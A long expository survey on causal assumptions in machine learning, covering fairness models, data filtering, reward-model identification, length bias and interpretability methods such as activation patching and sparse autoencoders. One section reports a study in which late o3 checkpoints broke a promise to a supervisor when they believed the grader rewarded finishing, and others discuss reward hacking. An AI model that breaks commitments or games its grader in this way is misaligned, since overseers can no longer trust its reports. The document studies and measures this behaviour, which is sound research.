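Loftus (2024), in *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, argues that causal models face pressure both from scientific perfectionists, who accept only correct models, and from computer scientists, who prefer methods that seem to need few or no assumptions. Loftus, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, wants researchers to treat causal models as tools and judge whether they are good enough for a particular purpose. For instance, classical mechanics is false, but an engineer can safely use it to control a car.

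The argument relies partly on how people use models that claim only to predict. In four leading medical journals in 2010, 56% of observational studies recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a randomised trial to confirm it. Loftus concludes that people want causal answers and draw causal conclusions anyway. Researchers who avoid causal assumptions leave readers, who know less about the data, to make their own.

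Loftus also holds that causal models are easier to refute than predictive ones, and that this is usually an advantage. If an experiment changes X and Y stays the same, the claim that X causes Y has failed, but a model that only predicts Y from X can remain in use. An objection should not count against a causal model if it applies equally to the predictive model that people would use instead.

The two medical cases support this view. Readers could easily draw a causal conclusion from either model, and a simple graph would have given doctors or patients something specific to correct. At the next project meeting, the doctors who heard the asthma rule identified the missing path through treatment.

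The argument is weaker for graphs that supply numbers for automatic corrections. A correction based on an estimate with the wrong sign is worse than no correction, and the COMPAS results show that one doubtful arrow can change the sign. Loftus accepts that conclusions based on an untested assumption should carry a warning about it. For COMPAS, an auditor could report that every graph tried showed an overall disadvantage for non-white defendants, and that the effect through age and sex changes direction depending on whether the graph includes an arrow nobody can defend. A court could use the first finding but should not adjust anyone's score based on the second.

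## Finding the causal assumptions in a foundation model's data, preference training and benchmarks

An auditor who doubts the COMPAS estimates can point to the arrow between race and age. Foundation models seldom come with a graph, so critics have to work out the causal assumptions from what the developers did. Four questions can expose them at each of the stages that Binkyte and colleagues distinguish, from pre-training to evaluation:

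| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| What did the developers select? | Correlations that the selection itself created |
| What did they vary? | Which effects the data can separate (overlap) |
| What did they hold fixed? | Causal paths that they accepted or never tested |
| Which common causes did they ignore? | Hidden confounding |

### Filtered pages and replaced names

Developers usually filter web text before pre-training, which can mislead a model. Suppose that, of 1,000 pages of medical advice, half are accurate and, independently, half are well written. A filter keeps pages that are well written or linked to by medical sites, which link to all the accurate pages and no others. It therefore discards the 250 pages that are neither accurate nor well written. Half of the well-written pages it keeps are accurate, compared with all of the badly written ones. A model trained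 on these pages could learn that clumsy prose is a sign of good advice. The pattern is real in the kept pages, so nobody could tell from them alone that the filter had produced it.

Developers also alter text, for instance by replacing the names of people and organisations. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether it described Gates as a founder or a visitor. The model answered "founder", which is true of Gates but not what the sentence describes.

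In their graph, the text X and the names E both affect the answer Y. An arrow also joins X and E, but the data can't determine its direction. A writer may start with a person in mind and choose words to fit, or the text may determine which names appear. To estimate the effect of the text, they average over names:

$$\Pr(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_E \Pr(Y\mid X,E)\,\Pr(E)$$

If names influence the text, they are confounders, and this formula gives the full effect of the text. If the text determines the names, they are mediators, and the formula leaves out the part of the effect that runs through them. It is then the right formula only if the developer has decided not to count that part.

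Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, one to identify relations between named entities and one to answer questions about a passage. Their own method represents each name by a random point among the internal vectors for that name and its nearest neighbours, so that "Bill Gates" becomes a blend of similar people. Scores are out of 100:

| Names in training | Relations, familiar data | Relations, shifted data | Questions, familiar data | Questions, shifted data |
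|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Masked | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Random name of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Blend of similar names | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Masking did badly because names carry information that a model may legitimately need. A model that doesn't know whether a place is a city or a country, for example, can't distinguish "born in city" from "born in country". The blend keeps more of this information. The gains on questions are partly a product of the test, since its makers created the shifted data by substituting the answers. The test makers and the developers who replaced names in training both assumed that the correct answer should change to match the substituted name.

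That assumption suits some uses better than others. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) substitutes names to create conflicts between a supplied document and what a model learned earlier, then trains the model to follow the document. This is appropriate when the document is reliable, but it could also teach the model to repeat a document's mistakes. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) tried replacing organisation names in the training text for a model that marks private information. The replacements matched the originals only by language and type, and they didn't help, so the final version kept the original names. One possible reason is that a new name can fit badly with the rest of its sentence, so the edit changes more than the name.

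### What a reward model has to assume

Preference training is where developers most directly teach a model which answers people want. Raters see a prompt and two answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x depends on the difference between their rewards:

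$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so even perfect data can determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

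During training, the language model writes answers that no rater has compared. The reward model must therefore predict what raters would choose if someone showed them those answers, which is a question about an intervention. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out assumptions under which recorded choices can answer it:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one this rater would make if assigned this prompt and these answers. The assumption becomes doubtful if, say, raters favour whichever answer appears on the left and nobody records the order.
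- No hidden confounding: the choice a rater would make about any given texts is unrelated to which texts the rater actually saw.
- Overlap: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.
- Latent sufficiency: a limited set of features, such as topic, truthfulness and length, captures everything in the texts that affects the rewards.

Overlap can't hold literally for text, because almost every possible pair of answers is missing from any dataset. Latent sufficiency makes a weaker condition enough, namely that every combination of the *features* can appear. Write L(x; y, y′) for the choice a rater would make, with 1 meaning y, and let z stand for the features of the prompt and of each answer. Then

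$$\Pr\big(L(x;y,y')=1\big)=\Pr\big(L=1\mid z_x,\,z_y,\,z_{y'}\big)$$

The right-hand side comes from recorded choices about other texts with the same features. The prompt's features matter because they can change which answer is better. For instance, a summary should usually be more concise than a story. In practice, nobody specifies the features, so the reward model has to learn the features from the same choices.

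### Experts who write the prompts they rate

Many preference datasets come from people who type a question and then choose between two answers to it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this can violate the assumption of no hidden confounding. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers, so expertise is a common cause of the prompt and the choice.

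In a version of the example with invented numbers, half of the users are experts, and they write 80% of the specialised prompts and 20% of the everyday ones. Whatever the prompt, 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer the technical answer.

| | Specialised prompts | Everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the technical answer, users rate their own prompts | 68% | 32% |
| Prefer the technical answer, prompts assigned at random | 50% | 50% |

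A reward model fitted to the first row learns to score technical answers higher when the question is specialised. The 36-point difference comes entirely from who asked. A patient who types in the name of a rare diagnosis would then get a technical answer, although 80% of non-experts prefer plain language.

Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding, but a 50% preference corresponds to equal rewards. This suggests that people don't care how technical an answer is, when both groups care a great deal. The developer would need to record expertise and estimate a separate reward for each group.

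### When two good qualities almost always go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 on qualities including truthfulness and instruction-following, to test weak overlap. They set the true reward to one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of answers. The reward models received only the texts and labels. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, and the sets differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following.

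In the shifted test, one answer in every pair was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Only such conflicting pairs show which quality counts for more. If the score differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives the second column here:

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data |
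|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on shifted data lost almost half of its margin over guessing. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.7 points, so a developer who tested on familiar data would hardly have noticed a problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to an ordinary dataset. Some conflicting pairs remain even at 0.9, so in principle more data could solve the problem. Because the labels came from a formula instead of people, the cause of the decline is clear, but its size in real preference data is unknown.

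### Erasing the type of prompt

The other experiment combined confounding with weak overlap. It used a dataset in which some raters judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The helpfulness raters had mostly asked for assistance, while the harmlessness raters had tried to provoke bad behaviour. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for how each type of rater would have judged answers to the other type's prompts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective.

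They compared three reward models, each of which knew the rater's objective. The basic model took the objective as one more input. The two-headed model learned a shared set of features from the text, then used a separate predictor for each objective. The adversarial model added a network with parameters φ that tries to guess the objective from the shared features:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\max_{\phi}\ \mathcal L_{\text{reward}}(\theta,w)-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{guess}}(\theta,\phi)$$

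Here θ produces the features and w holds the two predictors. Training φ makes the guesses of the objective as good as possible, while training θ makes them as bad as possible without losing too much accuracy on preferences. Developers often have no record of the prompt type, so the objective stands in for it. If the features no longer reveal the objective, the predictors can't rely on the prompt type.

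Accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness rater judging a provocative prompt, was as follows:

| Prompts that match the objective in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial method helped most when mismatched cases were rare but present. When prompt type fully determined the objective, all three models scored below 55%, and the adversarial one did worst. Yet it had the highest score on matched cases, 68.4%, so it would have looked best in an ordinary test.

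The method fails in the last row because raters with each objective judge only one type of prompt in the training data. It also requires a record of each rater's objective, which most datasets lack. If prompt type affects what people want for good reasons, removing information about prompt type from the features can also discard useful information, as happened when features were forced to be similar across hospitals with different pneumonia rates.

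Judging from the table, a modest change in data collection seems able to achieve something that a change of architecture can't. Giving raters the other type of prompt in 10% of cases raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the basic model's by only 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts at random where possible, asking raters for their reasons, and generating pairs of answers that differ in one feature. The last requires someone to change, say, an answer's tone without changing its content.

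### Whether length is a bias

Reward models often give higher scores to longer answers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw a graph with an arrow from length to the rater's choice that bypasses the answer's true reward. They want a reward model that would give an answer the same score if only its length had been different. Checking this directly would require rewriting each answer with the same content in half the words, which is hard to do.

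They therefore use a consequence of their graph, which is that such a model's scores must be statistically independent of length. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$-\sum\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{w})-r(x,y_{l})\big)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. MMD measures how different two distributions are, and P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in length bin m. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary under their graph but not sufficient.

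The graph may also be wrong. Suppose that 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, because writers who know more also write more. A reward model that scored quality perfectly would give long answers higher scores on average, and the penalty would make its scores less accurate. A variant of the method compares lengths separately among chosen and rejected answers, which allows long answers to be chosen more often. A footnote in the paper defines "true" causality as what the user believes to be true, so the judgement that length is spurious comes from the user.

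Other researchers doubt that judgement. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) rejects the idea that length is merely a spurious correlation. Its narrower goal is that extra words alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. It tests this on mathematics questions, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. The direction of the bias also varies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's features into causal and non-causal ones. In its experiments, ordinary reward models gave long mathematical answers lower scores, a bias that a fixed penalty on length would have worsened.

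Length is also only one of many surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the question. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that removing one bias can strengthen another. A small invented example illustrates how, with a penalty of 1 point per 100 words:

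| Answer | Words | Original reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 300 | 5 | 2 |
| Short, cautious and correct | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The reward model always gave slightly higher scores to confident answers, but this did not change which answer won while long answers were scoring highest.

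Developers usually check a correction to a reward model on a fixed set of answers, where the reward may no longer depend on length. Training then moves the language model towards answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric computed on the fixed set alone can be used to tell whether a bias has been removed or has only moved, even by someone who knows the true rewards. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to tell. They recommend training a language model against the corrected reward, then measuring its accuracy and the length, confidence and flattery of its answers.

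### Two reasons for the same good behaviour

A model trained with preference training or other reinforcement learning may do what its developers intend because they intend it, or because it expects a reward from the grader, the process that scores its outputs. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. This is another failure of overlap, because ordinary training rarely includes cases where the motives would lead to different behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compare the problem to Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier, which gave right answers by recognising the hospital.

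Their method changes what the model believes about the grader:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, from an imagined world where the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer's leadership wants the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

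The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models act, so the copies can't simply imitate AI behavior described in them. Changing only the belief about the grader did not work in early tests. A model that cares about its developers may infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership wanted it too. Making the developers' preference conflict with the grader's removes this ambiguity.

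Let p be the rate of a behaviour in the copy that believes the grader rewards it, and q the rate in the other copy. The measure compares the odds of the behaviour in the two copies:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this measure to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and breaking that promise was the way to finish the job.

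| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In tests of harmless coding-style choices, the gap also grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict, but changed little when the conflict was between users and leadership.

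The method assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs, which is a modularity assumption like the one behind interventions on race or sex. There is some evidence against this, since both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. Because both copies share this effect, it distorts the comparison between them less. Differences in how convincing the documents are could bias the gap for any one version of o3, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew, because every version received the same documents.

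Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the right party, although the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Their evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of a model that is now old.

### A multiplication benchmark as a graph

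Benchmarks carry causal assumptions too. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, asked a chatbot whether someone would eat before 7:00 if they started at 4:30, collected $800 at each stop, took ten minutes between stops and wanted to eat once they had $10,000. The chatbot calculated 3 hours and 20 minutes, which would end at 7:50, but still answered yes. That answer is correct because 13 stops take about two hours. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count this as a success, so a claim that its scores measure reasoning assumes that sound steps caused the correct answers.

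Leeb and colleagues want researchers to draw such assumptions as graphs, and offer three templates: a known confounder, a mediator, and a correlation whose source nobody knows. Their most detailed example builds on *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), which examined questions such as 23 × 18 and counted how often their numbers occurred in a model's training text. The model was more accurate when the numbers were common. They draw three graphs for this kind of benchmark:

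| Graph | What it claims | What a low score on some numbers would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known confounder | Frequency in training text affects both the choice of numbers and accuracy | The model has seen too few examples |
| Frequency left out | Numbers and accuracy correlate for an unstated reason | Some numbers are "difficult" |
| Unknown common cause | Something else affects both frequency and accuracy | Unclear until someone finds the cause |

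The four questions help to choose between the graphs. The benchmark's designers select the numbers, vary them across test items and hold the wording fixed. If they never look at the training text, they ignore frequency and may choose the middle graph, which names the pattern without explaining it. The bottom graph is the safest choice, since the 2022 study found a correlation and did not claim a causal effect. Roundness is a possible common cause, because numbers such as 10 and 20 are both frequent in text and easy to multiply.

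Frequency may also be misplaced as a common cause in the top row. Leeb and colleagues expect some numbers to remain harder even if the designers draw them at random. A common cause can't produce a correlation with something drawn at random, so if they are right, frequency fits better as a mediator. Choosing 23, for example, determines how often the model has seen the number it is given, and that affects the model's accuracy.

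Leeb and colleagues, like Loftus, judge a graph by its usefulness, and they think one that doesn't conflict with the data may be good enough. That standard is sensible for starting an investigation, but several graphs meet it here, and they imply different remedies. A developer could test the graphs by training two small models on the same text, but giving one of them many extra passages that contain the number 23 and aren't about multiplication. If that model multiplies by 23 more accurately, frequency has an effect of its own and more text would help. If the two models do equally well, the developer should look for another cause.

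## What interpretability research assumes about causes inside a model

A developer has to train a second model to find out whether seeing a number more often makes a model better at multiplying by it. Questions about what happens inside one trained network look much easier to answer. A network turns its input into an output through layers of numbers called activations, and an experimenter can record any activation, change its value and run the rest of the computation. Each activation is computed from earlier ones by a known formula, so the network amounts to a structural causal model without noise or hidden confounders.

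An experimenter can be sure that changing certain internal numbers changed the model's output. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that those numbers encode the location of a landmark and that the model's ordinary answers depend on them. This claim about a mechanism requires assumptions about what the numbers represent and how the network works without intervention.

### Activation patching and the idle route

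Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component, such as a layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

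If the patch changes the answer, the component matters for recalling the city. In a 2026 position paper, Lin and Liu ask interpretability researchers to list their identification assumptions. They name three that a claim about the mechanism would need: the components under study account for every causal route to the answer, the patch does not switch on a route that is normally idle, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because other components sometimes take over when an experimenter disables one.

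A feature may involve many activations at once, so researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and **a**_A and **a**_B are the activations in the stored run and the new run, the patched activations are

$$\mathbf a_B^{\text{patched}}=\mathbf a_B+(\mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf a_A-\mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf a_B)\,\mathbf v$$

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how this can mislead. It turns an input x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal clearly travels through h₃. Nothing depends on h₁, and h₂ would affect the output but is always zero. Here is what happens when we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 3:

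| Direction patched | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h₃ | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h₂ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The last patch is as successful as the one on h₃ when judged by the output, but it works by using the difference in h₁ to push h₂ to a value that no real input produces. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles are somewhat arbitrary in such a small network, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer would swap them. In a real language model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, so the distinction is harder to dismiss.

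They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had traced this ability to attention heads, which move information between words. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. An MLP layer between these two groups of heads transforms the activations at each word separately, and it had seemed to contribute very little.

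Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find the direction in that layer along which patching did most to make the model prefer the wrong name. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In the table, a figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
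|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that has no effect | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, yet patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. The layer's output formula discards at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions, so they affect nothing later. Removing the discarded part of the direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, as it would in the last row of the toy example. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. So patching a direction can locate a real mechanism, but the change in output doesn't show whether it has.

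Makelov and colleagues also show that editing a fact in a model's weights can work through a pathway the model does not normally use. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited weights.

### Whose features a sparse autoencoder finds

Patching needs candidates to patch. Individual neurons, the hidden units of the MLP layers, were an obvious choice, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations **x** from a long list of features **f**, only a few of which are active at a time:

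$$\mathbf f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf f+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(\mathbf f)$$

The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and S penalises having many active features. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature, give it a label such as "legal language", and then turn it up or down to see how the output changes. To call the feature part of the model's mechanism, they must assume that the autoencoder has recovered units the model actually uses. Lin and Liu add that each feature must stand for one concept and not split into simpler features, and that the list of features must include everything relevant.

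Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested two of these assumptions. To test completeness, they added features from a large autoencoder to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the smaller autoencoder then reconstructed the activations better, it had been missing something. In one comparison on GPT-2 Small, 657 of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 features, or 43%, had no close match among the smaller one's 768. Lin and Liu give the figure as about a third. One of the missing features responded to the phrase "make sure". Between two autoencoders of the same size, 94% of features had a match, so the gap came mostly from size rather than random differences in training.

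Adding features to a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee that it will find the units the model uses, because the penalty on active features can favour other units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. An autoencoder with six features can have one for each colour and shape, so it needs two to describe a blue square. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one, which lowers the penalty. If an auditor then turns off the "blue square" feature and the output changes, the auditor can't tell whether the model was using the colour, the shape or the combination.

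Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training another autoencoder on the features of a large one. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, but also for words starting with a capital E. These parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original features, so the decomposition is incomplete. The experiments also used two small, old models. Leask and colleagues still think autoencoders can be useful, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. That advice is reasonable for an engineer who wants to steer a model, but following it means giving up the claim that the autoencoder finds the model's own features.

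### How much freedom an alignment map may have

In causal abstraction, which Mossé and colleagues applied to race, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows, then checks whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability and as protection against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

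For the sentences with two names, the algorithm might have one inner variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. A test of this hypothesis works as follows:

1. Take the sentence about Anna and Ben, where the repeated name came second, and another sentence where it came first.
2. Run the algorithm on the first sentence, but give the inner variable its value from the other. The algorithm now answers "Ben" instead of "Anna".
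3. Use an alignment map φ to translate the network's activations for both sentences into new coordinates, some of which stand for the inner variable.
4. Copy those coordinates from the other sentence into the first, translate back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
5. Repeat with many pairs of sentences and count how often the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Researchers train φ to maximize this count, then measure it on new sentences. Most use linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations.

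Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a restriction, the test can't show which algorithm a network uses. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under a few conditions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and could in principle produce any output. The map φ can then recover the whole input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's inner variable, and translate back to activations that produce the required answer, so φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

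The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues did learn some. With a flexible map, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly on the task with two names. With a linear map, a model with 410 million parameters came close to a perfect match only when fully trained. In a simpler task, the algorithm's variables seemed easier to find in the early layers with linear maps, but that pattern vanished with flexible maps.

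Linear maps avoid the trivial result, but using them assumes that the model encodes the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, which might help. A researcher could report the simplest map that works and compare it with the simplest one that works for an untrained copy of the network. This comparison would be evidence of what training added, though it would not single out one algorithm.

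### What researchers disclose

Lin and Liu argue in their May 2026 paper that researchers should state these assumptions before someone else discovers that they fail. They chose ten well-known interpretability papers, and one person coded each on four dimensions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for identifying it? | 2 explicit claims without a basis, 8 implicit claims |
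| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper include a test that could refute the claim? | 0 yes, 3 in part, 7 no |
| Does a validation score take the place of stated assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

A validation score is a number such as the size of a patch's effect or the rate of agreement with an algorithm. The two papers that clearly separated such scores from assumptions, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were both about how the scores mislead.

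In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, and neither found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Lin and Liu picked the first ten papers on purpose, so we can infer little from them about the field as a whole. In the second audit, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, so they could hardly have found a section on assumptions, which would be in the main text. They also agreed on how much a paper disclosed in only 57% of cases, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. (Lin and Liu report this as a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that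 papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect. They also fault the original study of the two-name task for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' objection, which appeared after that study.

Their proposal doesn't depend on the counts. They want conferences to require five things:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
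2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the paper gives a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For a patched direction in an MLP layer, the fourth requirement could be the check that Makelov and colleagues used, in which they removed the part of the direction that has no effect and patched again.

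Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that the rule covers only papers that use causal language, but this leaves a loophole because researchers could drop the word "causal" and let readers draw the same conclusion. The second is that formal requirements are premature. They reply that researchers may use any causal framework and need only state what their interventions already assume. The third is that the sections would become boilerplate, and they can only ask reviewers to tell substance from routine.

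People also can't list an assumption they haven't noticed. Makelov and colleagues had to discover the idle route, and Sutter and colleagues had to show how much the linear maps were contributing. A disclosure rule would make such discoveries easier to apply to later papers, but it would not replace the experiments.

### The return to single neurons

If neurons were understandable, researchers would not need a second network to propose features or a map to find them. Several studies from 2026 support the idea that neurons are understandable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used neurons directly to trace how a model produces an output.

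*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its classic examples of tangled neurons. Counting the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

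In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer evidence closer to a causal test. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, and switched neurons off to check. One neuron in a Llama model activates for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

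These findings weaken one worry about autoencoders, because a neuron is certainly part of the network. They give less support to the assumption that an explanation is complete. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. Patching one neuron can also separate it from others that normally cancel its effect, which is another way to describe the illusion Makelov and colleagues found.

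Even if each neuron is easy to describe, the full explanation of one output may also involve far too many neurons to check by hand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. Its sparsity figures come from a single model, according to a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In that model, keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the prediction error by 2.9%. The reply applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

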